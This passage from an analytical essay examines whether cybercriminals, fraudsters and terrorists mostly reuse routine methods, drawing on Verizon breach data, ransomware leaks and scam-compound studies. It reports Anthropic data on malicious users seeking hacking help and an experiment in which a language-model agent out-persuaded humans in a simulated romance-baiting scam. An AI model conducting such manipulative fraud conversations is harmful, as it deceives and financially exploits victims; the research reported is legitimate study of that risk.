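The *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), an annual study by the telecoms company Verizon, covers more than 22,000 breaches between November 2024 and October 2025. Excluding breaches that began with an employee's mistake or misconduct, 31% started with an exploited vulnerability, up from 20% a year earlier. Credential abuse, such as logging in with a stolen password, had been the most common way in, but its share fell from 22% to 13%.

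Part of the fall in credential abuse comes from a change in categories. Verizon began to separately count pretexting, in which an attacker wins someone's trust with an invented story, often over the phone. Under the old categories, credential abuse would have been at 16%. It also appeared at some stage in 39% of the breaches, so stolen passwords remain very useful to attackers who get in some other way.

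The 31% includes zero-days as well as flaws that had been public for years, so it does not mean that attackers have become more inventive.

The breaches are also not a random sample. Verizon gets its records from almost 100 contributors, including investigators, police forces and insurers, and the contributors change from year to year. This time it also gathered many more cases in bulk from well-known extortion and espionage campaigns and from the activity of ransomware groups. A single campaign can add hundreds of breaches, so a few large ones could raise the share involving exploited vulnerabilities even if most attackers didn't change their methods. Verizon's percentages are also shares of breaches, not of damage, and a few outbreaks such as WannaCry and NotPetya can account for most of the damage.

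### Slow patching or AI?

Commentators disagree about why exploitation rose. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* attributes the rise to slow patching and notes that the breaches took place before the surge in AI-assisted searches for flaws. CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* reports that the researchers put the change down more to companies' trouble keeping up with patches than to AI. Verizon's press release, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), puts more weight on AI, which it describes as speeding up attacks "from months to hours". Computer Weekly's *Vulnerability exploitation now primary origin of data breaches* also emphasises AI, but acknowledges that Verizon gathered the data before Anthropic released Claude Mythos, a model that alarmed the security industry.

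There is good evidence that patching got slower. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited. In 2025, the organisations in Verizon's data fully patched 26% of the listed vulnerabilities they had, down from 38% the year before. The median time to fully patch one rose from 32 days to 43.

The organisations fixed more flaws than before, but the number they needed to fix grew faster. The typical one had 16 of the listed flaws to deal with in 2025, up from 11 in 2024.

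However, slow patching probably doesn't explain the whole trend. According to Verizon, exploitation's share was already rising in the previous year's data, which came mainly from 2024, when organisations patched faster than in any other year it measured. Something else was presumably raising the share, perhaps a few big campaigns, changes in the sample, a larger supply of exploitable flaws or, conceivably, AI.

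The best evidence on AI comes from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. It gave Verizon data on 793 malicious users it had taken action against between March 2025 and February 2026. The median user sought help with about 15 hacking techniques. Verizon compared the techniques with a public catalogue of malware and found that 55 known programs already used the median technique. Fewer than 2.5% of the observations involved a technique that one known program or none used.

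The users Anthropic caught seem to have used AI mainly to carry out routine methods faster or more cheaply. But Anthropic sorted their activity into a catalogue of existing techniques, so the comparison could identify rare techniques but not wholly new ones. The data also exclude anyone Anthropic didn't catch.

This also doesn't show that AI's help made attacks succeed more often. Of the techniques for getting into a network that these users asked about, 44% concerned phishing and 32% concerned exploiting vulnerabilities, yet phishing's share of breaches has barely changed in recent years. The evidence therefore supports slow patching better than AI as an explanation for the rise over the period Verizon covers, but the data cannot show how much of it either one caused.

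### Old flaws and faster exploits

Attackers seem to be getting quicker to exploit new flaws. Verizon says zero-days are increasing from year to year, and *Security Stagflation*, from the Center for Internet Security, reports that exploitation increasingly begins before a fix exists. This conflicts with one prediction of the work-averse model, that mass attackers will be slow to turn new vulnerabilities into exploits. It does not necessarily conflict with the finding that they keep using old ones, because they can add new exploits without giving up any that still work.

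In February 2026, CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities contained 1,526 flaws, and one of Verizon's research partners had detected attempts to exploit 991 of them during the previous twelve months. Nearly half of the 991 were attacked persistently, on an average of 96% of days. Of these persistently attacked flaws, 80% had been publicly registered before 2024, so defenders had had about two years or more to fix them.

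Detected attempts include ones that failed, and many probably come from automated programs that try the same exploit on every machine they find. But a work-averse attacker would behave in roughly this way, since leaving such a program running takes very little effort.

Attackers do stop using some old flaws. Verizon also examined about 1.4 million observations, over six years, of how often attackers returned to a flaw after a quiet period. After 30 days of quiet, the chance that they would exploit the flaw within the next 30 days had fallen by about half. It had halved again after 90 days, and once more after around nine months. After about a year, it was no higher than for a flaw that nobody had exploited. Verizon suggests that attackers can build and maintain only a limited number of exploits at a time, which is close to the reasoning of Allodi and colleagues. It warns that AI could change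 this by automating the work.

The work-averse model can accommodate such a change. Attackers have less reason to wait as new exploits take less work to make. If exploits took no work at all, the model would describe an attacker who can exploit any flaw at will, which is the assumption Allodi and colleagues set out to replace. The Internet Explorer pair was a small example, because a second exploit that took almost no work appeared where the model would otherwise have ruled it out. The same could happen with many other flaws if AI makes exploits easy to write. The model's equations might still hold in that case, but the advice that Allodi and colleagues drew from the model would not. They suggested that a company could often block the one exploit in circulation and leave the rest of a program's flaws alone, which would be dangerous if attackers could produce another exploit in an afternoon.

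The old exploits would probably remain profitable as well, because patching slows down more than the model assumes. In Verizon's largest set of records, 35% of cases of the listed flaws were still open 28 days after detection in 2025. If patching had continued at that rate, fewer than one of 200,000 vulnerable machines would have remained after a year. Instead, the open share levelled off at about 9%, which would leave about 18,000 of those machines vulnerable.

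## Hired services, ready-made tools and copied manuals

Old exploits take little effort to keep using, partly because the people who use them seldom wrote them. These people may not own the servers they attack from or know how to launder the money. Others sell them the exploits, the servers and the laundering. Researchers call this trade cybercrime-as-a-service, a market in which offenders rent tools, access or labour instead of supplying their own. It offers some of the best support for premise 2, but it also raises an obvious difficulty, because somebody has to build the tools that others rent.

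### How the trade developed

In the 1990s, hacking went from the lone experiments of the previous decade to something more like a craft. Hughes and colleagues describe a core of skilled hackers surrounded by apprentices, who started with other people's tools and barely understood how they worked. The tools on sale were hard to use, so customers also paid for help setting them up. Sellers then found it more profitable to charge for access to a tool and the help together. From the 2000s, groups specialised in single steps, such as breaking into networks or renting out hijacked computers.

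In *Cybercrime is (often) boring*, Collier, Clayton and colleagues use Zeus, a program for stealing bank logins, to show how a tool became a service. Zeus appeared in 2007 and sold for several thousand dollars a copy. Each buyer had to tailor it to a particular bank, or buy a file that did so, and then find a way to get it onto victims' computers. The market for Zeus itself disappeared after somebody leaked the source code. People who knew the program then began charging a monthly fee to configure and maintain it, so customers with very little skill could use it.

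Denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website or internet connection with traffic until it stops working, changed in a similar way. They became well known through protests in which volunteers directed their own computers at a target. Later, "booter" services sold the attacks to anyone, including online gamers who wanted to disconnect an opponent.

### One ransomware attack and its suppliers

Ransomware encrypts the files on a victim's computers so the attackers can charge for the key. *Money Over Morals* (Gray, Cable and colleagues, 2023) describes how gangs usually divide the work. A core group of operators develops the malware and leases it to affiliates, who attack the victims. A separate broker often supplies the stolen access. A typical attack might involve the following people, though one person can do several of the jobs.

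| Who | What they contribute | What the work demands |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability researcher | Discovers and publishes a software flaw | Deep technical knowledge |
| Developer | Writes the malware and tests it against antivirus programs | Programming skill and regular adaptation |
| Access broker | Gets into a company's network and sells the way in | Anything from sending deceptive emails to exploiting flaws |
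| Affiliate | Explores the network, copies data, launches the malware and bargains with the victim | Practical skill at intrusion and much of the obstacle-handling |
| Administrator | Runs the servers, the payment page and the site that publishes stolen data | Patience and basic technical knowledge |

The vulnerability researcher is usually not a criminal, and may have published the flaw so that companies could protect themselves.

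It is not obvious how much skill an affiliate, the person who uses the hired ransomware, needs. Collier and Clayton (2022), in *A “sophisticated attack”?*, say that ransomware services supply almost everything, and that the buyer only has to deliver the malware, set a price, and collect and launder the money. They class such buyers as entrepreneurs, who may have no idea how their tools work and whose creativity goes into running the business. But they also say that people who succeed in breaking into companies tend to have skills like those of professional security testers, including a lot of practical knowledge gained from experience. Even these people nearly always work through a list of known exploits.

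Both descriptions may be accurate, but for different affiliates. An affiliate who buys access to a small firm with no security staff has much less to do than one who has to break into a well-defended hospital. According to an article from the CFR, an American foreign-policy think tank, the brokers are experienced hackers who break into a corporation and sell the access to less experienced criminals, who carry out the extortion.

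The way one gang divided its ransoms suggests that affiliates were hard to replace. Gray and colleagues examined 32 addresses that had received ransoms for Conti, one of the largest ransomware groups, and found that 17 of them immediately split the money between two accounts. Conti's most common share was 20%, which would leave an affiliate with $800,000 of a $1 million ransom. If anyone could have done the affiliate's job by following instructions, Conti should have been able to keep more. However, the split doesn't show that affiliates were inventive, because they may have had to pay for access out of their share, and they could take their business to a rival gang.

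Other crimes require less work from the offender. In 2020, a 17-year-old in Lincolnshire copied the website of a company that sells gift vouchers and bought Google adverts that placed his version above the real one. He made £6,000 in a week. Police found that his PayPal accounts had received £323,000, and the court put his benefit from crime at more than £2.1 million, mostly because the cryptocurrency he bought had soared in value. The judge called the fraud sophisticated, but Collier and Clayton describe it as "pretty run-of-the-mill".

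Collier and Clayton think that nearly everyone involved has a reason to exaggerate how sophisticated attacks are. Offenders want to look clever, companies want to look unlucky instead of careless, and police and security firms want credit or money for dealing with a formidable enemy. After hackers stole customer details from the internet provider TalkTalk in 2015, the company described them as very smart. They were teenagers using a technique that had been known since before they were born. Collier and Clayton accept that some attacks are sophisticated, including Stuxnet and SolarWinds, but official statements are a poor guide to which ones.

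The pair conclude that entrepreneurs make up the vast majority of offenders who directly cause serious harm, but they give no count to support this. The claim is also only about the number of offenders, so a small number of more skilled offenders could still do most of the damage.

### The tedium of keeping it running

Rented services need people to maintain them. Collier and colleagues did eleven interviews with people who helped run booters, whom they recruited through the services' own websites and chat channels. They also searched for discussions of maintenance work in an archive of 25 forums and chat channels, with more than 70 million posts going back to 2002. Their three case studies were botnets (networks of hijacked computers) and the booters that use them, the Zeus trade, and underground forums and markets.

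The interviewees spent most of their time on upkeep, dealing with failed servers, hosting companies that threw them out and customers who complained. Forum moderators read huge numbers of posts and abuse reports, often for about $20 a month or no pay.

The researchers identify eight features of this work. It is boring, supports crimes that other people commit, aims at stability, and earns little respect from hackers. It also tends to concentrate among a few providers, involves finding creative ways to avoid the police and bans, requires rules about what customers may do, and lets everyone involved blame someone else.

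The creative part matters most for premise 2. One booter provider had written a script to manage the accounts that received his customers' payments, to make the payment company less likely to restrict them. But few administrators understood their systems well. They handled constant obstacles by passing on rules of thumb and trying one thing after another until something worked, often without knowing why.

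Some of them quit because they were bored. "I had a Mirai botnet but got bored n deleted it", wrote one person. Mirai is malware that hijacks devices such as internet-connected cameras. Another gave up after almost a year because the work wasn't challenging enough. A few people with more talent respond differently. Marcus Hutchins, later a well-known security researcher, grew tired of his botnets and of the "whiny customers" of his hosting service, and turned to improving his own malware.

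A study like this can show what the work is like, but not how much of cybercrime it accounts for or how often people quit from boredom rather than fear of arrest or poor pay. The interviews covered only booters, and only people willing to talk. The researchers were also looking for tedium to some extent, since they followed the sociologist Susan Leigh Star's advice to seek out the hidden work behind any infrastructure, and chose forum posts that discussed it. They acknowledge picking the three services partly because they support other crimes, so this feature is not a finding. They believe the results apply to other services, such as hosting for criminals, which is plausible, but testing it would require interviews with the people who run those services.

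### What the gangs' own records show

Leaked records cover more serious offenders. In August 2021, a disgruntled affiliate posted some of Conti's training material on a criminal forum, including step-by-step instructions for working through a company's network. The group evidently expected affiliates to follow instructions for much of their work. But a manual, like a crime script, doesn't show how often its readers had to depart from it.

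In February 2022, a Ukrainian security researcher leaked Conti's internal chats in response to Russia's invasion. The main set contains 168,624 messages from 463 usernames, starting in June 2020. Gray and colleagues read through it and worked out the roles of the 50 most connected users. They found a business with managers, recruitment, a payroll and expense claims. Although Conti had its own malware, at least $21.9 million (70%) of the $31.2 million in expenses that they could identify went on salaries.

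Some of Conti's employees did not know they were working for criminals, so they can't have been thinking up ways to extort money from hospitals. They could still do a well-defined job that helped others extort it.

Lusthaus (2025) suggests that groups such as DarkSide and REvil could be considered cybercriminal firms. DarkSide was behind the 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel supplier, and REvil was behind the attack the same year on Kaseya, a software company.

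In another ransomware group, LockBit, the affiliates who dealt with victims could keep to the same procedure while developers updated the malware. *Inside LockBit* (2025) analyses a leak from the panel that the group used to manage its attacks. Affiliates followed a stable playbook in 51 negotiations with victims. Meanwhile, the newer version of the malware had more ways of evading defences than the one before.

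The most recent large leak came from Black Basta, which had attacked more than 500 organisations by the time its chats became public, according to Flare's *Deciphering Black Basta’s Infrastructure from the Chat Leak*. SecurityWeek's *Black Basta Leak Offers Glimpse Into Group’s Inner Workings* reports that the leaker posted the chats in February 2025 and accused the group of hacking Russian banks. The leak contains more than 200,000 messages, according to Gonzales (2025) in *Leaked Black Basta Chats Expose Ransomware Secrets & Infighting*, and covers about a year.

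Black Basta favoured readily available exploits but also reacted quickly to new security advisories, according to H-ISAC's *Inside Black Basta Chat Logs Expose Ransomware Operations* (2025), a bulletin for the health sector. LevelBlue's *A Deep Dive Into the Leaked Black Basta Chat Logs* says that members discussed how well their tools worked and argued about the ethics and legal consequences of attacking Ascension, an American hospital group. This did not amount to inventing a method, but it took more than following a manual, since members had to keep up with new advisories, compare tools and decide whether a target was worth attacking.

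The chats probably overrepresent problem-solving, because people have more reason to write to colleagues when something breaks or needs a decision than when the instructions work. But a member who solved a problem alone may have left no trace of it. Flare thinks that most or all of the Black Basta material is genuine but could not rule out tampering. It also concludes that much cybercrime takes place outside forums and public chats, so forum studies may miss some of the more capable offenders.

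### Where copying takes over

*Silicon den* (Anderson, Clayton and colleagues, 2021) analyses cybercriminals as entrepreneurs and divides the growth of a new crime into six stages: the preconditions that make it possible, the barriers to entry, the ways of scaling it up, the bottlenecks that restrict growth, the reasons defenders fail to stop it, and the saturation that eventually limits it. Collier and colleagues' evidence on booters fits these stages fairly well.

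| Stage | In the booter trade |
|---|---|
| Preconditions | Badly configured machines can be made to flood a target, and some gamers will pay to disconnect an opponent |
| Barriers to entry | A provider needs attack servers, a website and a way to take payments |
| Ways to scale | Providers serve many customers at once and resell capacity to one another |
| Bottlenecks | Few competent people are willing to manage the servers, and hosting companies ban them |
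| Weak defences | A service that the authorities close can often reopen elsewhere |
| Saturation | Rival services sell much the same thing, and customers leave if one is unreliable |

Invention matters most in the first two stages, when somebody has to notice the opportunity and get a method to work. Copying takes over as the crime scales up, because each new customer can use the method without repeating that work. Criminals need new ideas again when they hit bottlenecks, but these are often ideas about business. Collier and Clayton say the main novelty in recent years was that ransomware gangs switched from individuals to companies and began stealing data as well. Neither change needed a new kind of exploit, but stealing data meant that even a victim with backups had a reason to pay.

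Limited funding is another reason to copy. On the blog Light Blue Touchpaper, the researchers point out that a malware gang cannot raise venture capital and has to fund new products from its profits, which they compare to running a technology start-up "with the financial infrastructure of an ice-cream stall". Such a gang would probably rather buy something that already works than spend a year on research that might fail.

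The researchers based the framework on case studies and their own experience, and they claim only that it may help to predict which new crimes will succeed. The stages are easier to identify after a crime has gone through them. Ben Collier is also an author of *Silicon den*, the boredom study, the paper on sophistication and the work by Hughes and colleagues, so their agreement counts for less than that of four independent teams. The leaked chats are a useful check on these studies, and they show a similar division of labour but more skilled people.

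### Dependence on an inventive few

A critic could reply that routine users are only the most visible part of a system that includes many inventive people. Someone had to discover the flaw and write the malware, and someone has to rewrite it when antivirus programs begin to detect it. Administrators have to respond to every ban and arrest. Without these people, the customers' tools would soon stop working.

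This is right about the system as a whole, but premise 2 is about whether the person using the tool has to do anything new. A hypothetical example shows how much the two can differ. If a rented tool works for an average of 60 days before a new defence stops it, and the seller then takes three days to issue an update, a customer who can only notice the failure and install the update has a working tool for 60 of every 63 days, or 95% of the time. If there are 200 such customers, one person's work on the update saves all of them from having to adapt the tool themselves.

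The customer depends almost entirely on the seller. If the seller takes 30 days to respond, the figure falls to 67%. If the seller is arrested and nobody replaces him, the tool stops working permanently the next time defences change.

Some methods need such help far less often than others. Collier and Clayton say that phishing kits, ready-made packages for collecting passwords, have barely changed in 15 years. People can also keep using a leaked program such as Zeus without its author's help. Botnet owners, by contrast, regularly need new malware that antivirus programs do not yet detect.

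Most new types of attack originate outside the criminal underground, so the people who invent them are not all criminals whom the police could arrest. Criminals never use most of these discoveries on a large scale. But a few flaws in widely used software have been so easy to exploit that attackers hit very large numbers of systems within hours of the flaws being announced. Collier and Clayton's examples are Heartbleed in 2014 and a flaw in the Java logging tool Log4j in 2021.

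The objection does show that routine offenders are vulnerable to losing a few suppliers. One booter provider told Collier and colleagues that 70% of his attack capacity came from other services. The researchers suggest that repeated takedowns could be worthwhile even if the services reappear, because each takedown creates more dull work for administrators and may persuade some to quit.

Customers also have to find an honest seller in a market full of scammers, get the tool working and turn the proceeds into money they can spend. An AI system that relied on the same market would have to do these things too, or have a person do them.

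## Scripted persuasion and the choice of easy victims in fraud

Rented tools mostly act on machines, or on people who only have to click a link. Many frauds depend instead on a conversation with someone who asks questions, has doubts and can walk away. Nobody can script the whole conversation in advance, so fraud is a hard test for premise 2, the claim that using routine methods requires little handling of new situations.

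### What victims report losing

Fraud accounts for most of the money people report losing to internet crime. Americans reported losing almost $20.9 billion in 2025, 26% more than the year before, according to CyberScoop's *Cybercrime losses jumped 26% to $20.9 billion in 2025* (2026). Security Point Break's *Fraud, Not Hacking, Drove 2025 Cyber Losses* (2026) puts fraud's share at about 85%. These figures come from complaints to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), whose list of the costliest crimes includes the following:

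| Type of fraud | Reported loss in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Investment | $8.6 billion |
| Business email compromise | $3 billion |
| Tech and customer support | $2.1 billion |
| Confidence and romance | $929 million |
| Government impersonation | $798 million |

In business email compromise, a fraudster uses a hacked or imitated email account to get a company to send him money. Together with investment fraud, it makes up about 56% of reported losses. These categories describe what the fraudster pretended to offer or to be, so they don't show how much of the money went to people using routine methods. They also overlap, since a victim whose online lover talked her into a fake investment could be counted under either investment or romance.

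The US Federal Trade Commission gives a similar figure for losses to investment scams, the largest category. It put them at $7.9 billion in 2025, according to AARP, an organisation for older Americans. The two agencies may be counting some of the same complaints.

Both series miss victims who never complain. Some are ashamed, some think the money can't be recovered, and some still believe the investment is real. Under-reporting can distort the comparison between types of fraud as well as the total. Suppose that half of defrauded companies complained but only one in ten romance victims did, and that those who complained had typical losses. The true figures would then be about $6 billion for business email compromise and $9.3 billion for romance fraud, the reverse of their reported order.

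An older Australian estimate suggests that fraud complaints leave out many small losses. *Examining emerging fraud facilitated by the internet through crime scripts* (Leclerc and Morgenthaler, 2023) cites an official estimate that 1.6 million Australians experienced personal fraud in 2014–15, with losses of A$3 billion, or less than A$1,900 each. For the United States, HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025* gives about 453,000 fraud complaints and $17.7 billion in losses, or roughly $39,000 per complaint. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the Australian estimate includes card fraud and is a decade older, but we would expect such a gap if people mostly report large losses.

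Estimates of losses that try to correct for under-reporting can end up too high. The Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley warned in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (2016) that some widely circulated estimates of cybercrime losses rested on bad statistics and were wrong by orders of magnitude.

### Two frauds, step by step

Leclerc and Morgenthaler reviewed 19 studies of how offenders commit internet fraud, including one on ransomware. Three elements recurred across different types of fraud: communicating with the victim, recruiting "enablers" such as programmers or bank employees, and using money mules, who pass stolen money through their own accounts. All three involve dealing with people, who may refuse, cheat or ask awkward questions.

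Even phishing, which looks automatic, often includes a live conversation. In most of the Dutch cases that Leclerc and Morgenthaler describe, the offenders phoned the victim, pretended to work for the bank and asked for the code they needed to move the money. Some changes to a fraud take little work, though. During the pandemic, South Korean text-message fraudsters began offering free masks and vaccine bookings.

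As with other crime scripts, the evidence on improvisation is thin. Many of the studies covered only a few stages, and it was often unclear who used a particular tactic or when.

Romance-baiting combines a fake relationship with a fake investment. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) divides it into three stages, called Hook, Line and Sinker.

| Stage | What fraudsters can prepare | What needs a fresh response |
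|---|---|---|
| Hook: first contact | A fake profile, a "wrong number" text, standard questions about work, family and investments | Very little, because they drop people who seem unpromising |
| Line: weeks or months of building trust | A persona with a life story, answers to common objections, gradual hints about investing | The victim's news and moods, unexpected questions, occasional video calls |
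| Sinker: taking the money | A fake trading platform, small early profits, invented fees when the victim tries to withdraw | Resistance, second thoughts, judging how hard to press |

A well-chosen persona can prevent awkward questions. One trafficking survivor posed as a successful woman in the beauty industry because most men would not ask much about it.

Even when a worker has to write a new reply, the situation may be familiar. If a victim says his mother is ill, the playbook won't contain the exact words a sympathetic friend would send back, but a worker trained to comfort people is prepared to reply. Much of the Line stage therefore seems to require fluency and attention more than the ability to handle new situations.

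CEO fraud, in which someone pretends to be the head of a company and tells an employee to send money, is much shorter. *Fraud against businesses both online and offline* (Junger, Wang and Schlömer, 2020) examined 300 frauds against Dutch businesses, including 100 of this type. In the script it describes, the fraudster chooses a company and researches it, imitates the chief executive's email address, asks someone in finance for a transfer, and pushes them to pay.

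The names differ each time, but a fraudster posing as a chief executive always has to find out who runs the company and who can make payments. Imitating an email address is a standard trick, and the first request can come from a template. The employee's response is the first thing the fraudster can't fully prepare for. She may ask which deal the money is for, or ring the chief executive. A stock answer about urgency or secrecy may settle her question, but it won't help if she reaches her real boss.

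Another fraud in the same study, the ghost invoice, has no persuasion step. The fraudster makes up an invoice, or changes the bank details on a real one, sends it to a company and waits to see whether the company pays. If somebody in accounts spots the problem, the fraudster has lost very little and can send the next one.

### Work and training in the scam compounds

Crime syndicates run romance-baiting on a large scale, often from guarded compounds in Southeast Asia. Between 2022 and 2025, Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders. Of these, 115 were low-level scammers, mostly survivors of trafficking. The other 30 included team leaders, compound managers, money launderers and AI specialists.

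The companies in the compounds run formal training and can quickly put inexperienced people to work. Workers follow playbooks on how to guide a conversation, deal with objections and stay in character. One Malaysian survivor said the workers had scripted dialogues and "just had to copy and paste", but also described extensive training in how to manipulate a target emotionally. The syndicates can buy much of what they need. Identity documents for a social media profile often cost $70 to $100, and a Chinese survivor had heard from a team leader that a copy of a fake investment website, including its source code, cost a little over $200.

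The study's headline figure is that 87% of scam labour is systematised conversation that software could readily take over. This figure comes from a single division in Myanmar with about 300 staff. Gressel and colleagues worked out the division's structure from insiders' accounts, including floor plans that trafficking victims drew, and from staffing data that HR personnel confirmed. About 260 people worked on the Hook and Line stages, and the other 40 or so handled the Sinker stage, management, money laundering and technical work.

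The 87% is a share of the staff in one division, and nobody measured how often those workers had to depart from the playbook. It also doesn't show how much they contributed to the fraud's success, because the large payments come only after senior staff take over. In principle, all of those workers could follow the playbook exactly while the whole business depended on a few people who had to improvise.

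According to Gressel and colleagues, the Sinker stage "demands improvisation" and quick responses to a victim's resistance. This is evidence against premise 2 for the part of the fraud that brings in the most money. But syndicates may have other reasons to give this stage to senior staff. A mistake here wastes weeks of work, and managers may not want coerced workers near the money. Many of the tricks also look fairly standard, such as letting the victim withdraw a small profit and later inventing a fee or a frozen account. Most of the people interviewed had to hand their victims over before this stage, so they probably knew less about it.

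### An experiment on the middle stage

By 2025, workers in the compounds routinely used ChatGPT to translate, polish and draft messages, but Gressel and colleagues heard of no syndicate that had fully automated the Line stage. They tested whether a language model could do it.

For seven days, 22 volunteers exchanged WhatsApp messages with two partners, believing both were human. One was a person, and the other was an AI agent that used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. Both partners followed agendas drawn from scam playbooks and victims' chats. On the last day, each asked the volunteer to install a harmless app that stood in for a fraudulent investment platform. The agent persuaded 46% of the volunteers (about ten people), while the human partners persuaded 18% (about four). The volunteers also gave the agent higher scores for trust.

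The agent made some glaring mistakes, such as forgetting a volunteer's name or introducing itself twice. It recovered with excuses like "Sorry, I am so forgetful today", which people readily accepted. This counts as handling an obstacle, but an easy one, since one excuse will cover many different lapses if the other person already wants to believe it.

The researchers had also done a lot of the difficult thinking beforehand, so the language model had less to work out during the conversations. They wrote the agent's persona and instructions, and built software that summarised earlier chats, delayed replies, added typos and decided when to revive a conversation that had gone quiet.

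The percentages are a poor guide to how an agent would compare with real scammers. The human partners had six hours of training, while compound workers train for weeks and may be desperate to meet their quotas. The two partners recommended different apps, and one app may have been more appealing. The volunteers had also agreed to chat for at least 15 minutes a day, so the agent never had to win a stranger's attention, and nobody asked them for money. But the experiment is decent evidence that a language model can keep up a week of friendly, trust-building conversation, which is most of what the Line stage involves.

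### Why an implausible message can pay

Fraudsters can avoid many difficult conversations by choosing whom to talk to. In one type of fraud, an email promises a share of a fortune stuck in Nigeria, and the sender eventually asks those who reply to send money to get it. Herley (2012) argued in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* that this implausible and widely recognized story reduces replies but increases profits.

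The first email costs almost nothing to send, but persuading each person who replies takes a lot of work. The worst outcome for the fraudster is someone who corresponds for weeks and then backs out. A ridiculous story puts off most such people at the start. In Herley's model, the average return per person contacted is

d·t·G − (1 − d)·f·C

where d is the fraction of people contacted who are viable, meaning that they would pay if the fraudster pursued them. He pursues a fraction t of the viable people and a fraction f of everyone else. G is his net gain from a viable victim, and C is what he spends on pursuing someone who never pays.

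Suppose that one person in 1,000 is viable (d = 0.001), that G is $2,000 and that C is $20. If the fraudster pursues everyone, t and f are both 1, and he loses about $18 per contact:

0.001 × $2,000 − 0.999 × $20 = −$17.98

Now suppose that he words the email so that half of the viable people reply, but only 1% of the others. He gains about $0.80 per contact:

0.001 × 0.5 × $2,000 − 0.999 × 0.01 × $20 = $0.80

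Across a million emails, the filter turns a loss of $18 million into a profit of $800,000, even though it drives away 500 people who would have paid. But the filter has to work well. If 6% of the people who would not have paid replied, instead of 1%, the fraudster would lose money again.

Fraudsters do much worse as viable victims become rarer. In one of Herley's examples, a success brings in nine times what a failure costs. When the viable share of the population falls from 10% to 1%, the number of victims falls by a factor of almost 24, because there are fewer viable people to find and the fraudster also has to be more selective about whom he pursues.

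Selecting victims matters less if persuasion is cheap. If pursuing someone cost $1 instead of $20, the fraudster in the worked example could pursue everyone and make about $1 per contact, slightly more than he would with the filter. He could ignore the difference between easy and difficult people because the difficult ones would waste little of his money.

The evidence that real scammers use the story as a filter is indirect. Herley found that 51% of the emails in an online catalogue of scams mentioned Nigeria and another 34% mentioned some other West African country. This is consistent with his theory, but scammers may just be copying old letters. He did not compare the profits from differently worded emails.

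According to flyingpenguin's *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, a post on a security blog, the victims of these scams have mainly been well-educated people such as professors, doctors, lawyers and bankers. Herley, by contrast, described the ideal targets as the most gullible. His formula doesn't depend on gullibility, because it counts anyone who ends up paying as a viable victim, including a professor. But if the blog is right, his explanation of whom the email puts off needs some revision.

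Herley credits the scammers with skill in manipulation and considerable inventiveness in the rest of the scam. The filter presumably makes the conversations easier on average, but somebody still has to conduct them.

### When the target is one particular firm

The scam compounds provide more direct evidence of selection. In the first few conversations, workers find out a person's job, family background, daily schedule and investment experience, and the team decides whether to continue. They drop people who have little money, rarely reply or keep expressing doubts. Because they can drop doubters, workers have less need for good answers to doubters' questions.

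The car thief who passes over cars with alarms and the hacker who skips patched machines both choose targets that suit their method, so they don't have to change it. This works as long as suitable targets are plentiful and easy to find.

Choosing easy victims stops working when the offender needs one particular target. Suppose one company in 50 would pay a false request without checking it. A fraudster who tries 200 companies has about a 98% chance of at least one payment, if the companies respond independently. If he wants money from one named company, his chance is 2% unless he can get past its checks. He can't move on from a finance manager who insists on calling back, because she may be the only person who can approve the payment. He has to learn how the company handles payments, adjust his story and respond to whatever she says.

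Researching each target also costs more. Doubling the size of a mass mailing adds very little to its cost, but Herley points out that doubling the number of targets roughly doubles the cost of an attack that relies on researching each one.

Most CEO frauds probably fall in between, because the fraudster researches each company but can try another if the first refuses. Junger and colleagues found that fraudsters took the size of a business and the time of year into account, so they seem to select among companies too. They also concluded that vigilant employees were the best protection, which suggests that many fraudsters fail once somebody checks. But frauds that took more effort tended to bring in more money, so an offender who relies entirely on easy victims can do a lot of harm but may miss some of the largest payments.

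## Imitation, adaptation and invention among insurgents and terrorists

A fraudster who meets a suspicious finance manager can try another company, but insurgents usually cannot pick a different government to fight. That government also studies each attack and changes its defences. Insurgents and terrorists are therefore the offenders we would most expect to have to keep finding new methods, which makes them a hard test for premise 2. Some researchers say that terrorists repeat whatever has worked before, while others say that they innovate constantly.

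### Fifty years of familiar attacks

Much of the evidence for the conservative view comes from Adam Dolnik's doctoral thesis, *Tactical and Technological Innovation in Terrorist Campaigns* (2006). Dolnik surveyed about 50 years of attacks by type, from shootings and hostage-taking to suicide bombing, and then compared four groups in detail. He found the range of tactics "relatively limited and remarkably unchanging", and thought very few operations were creative in any way. The share of attacks using each tactic had also stayed fairly constant for 40 years. Terrorists got most of their weapons from friendly states, thefts from armouries or the black market, so they tended to use the cheaper kinds of weapons that armies already had.

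Dolnik distinguished radical innovation, in which a group adopts a technology or tactic it did not know about before, from incremental innovation, in which it gets better at using something it already has. He thought nearly all the important advances were incremental. Terrorists made better use of phones and computers, timed several attacks to coincide, and combined old tactics in one operation, as the planners of the 11 September 2001 attacks did.

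Here, a "radical" innovation has to be new to the group but not to the world, so a group that copies its neighbour's tactic may have innovated radically. Dolnik considered a stricter scheme from military studies, which separates innovation (developing something new) from adaptation (adjusting what one has) and emulation (copying another force). He dropped it because hardly anything terrorists have done would count as innovation. But the argument from precedent needs to distinguish copying from inventing, because copying is much easier for an offender.

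*Terrorist Innovation* (2016), a book chapter that uses the Islamic State as its example, also concludes that terrorists emulate and adapt, and that their technologies are never completely new. It defines innovation in almost exactly Dolnik's words, so it adds little independent support.

Terrorist groups repeat old tactics partly because they fear failure. According to Lawfare's *Drivers of Terrorist Innovation*, shootings, bombings and a handful of other methods make up the vast majority of attacks, and many groups are reluctant to risk anything else.

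The weakness of this evidence is that its categories are very broad. If a group changed how it builds, hides and delivers its bombs, a survey by type of attack would still record each attack as a bombing. Dolnik noticed this himself, finding little new in explosives but considerable ingenuity in how some groups concealed bombs and set them off.

### Three per cent of attacks, half of the deaths

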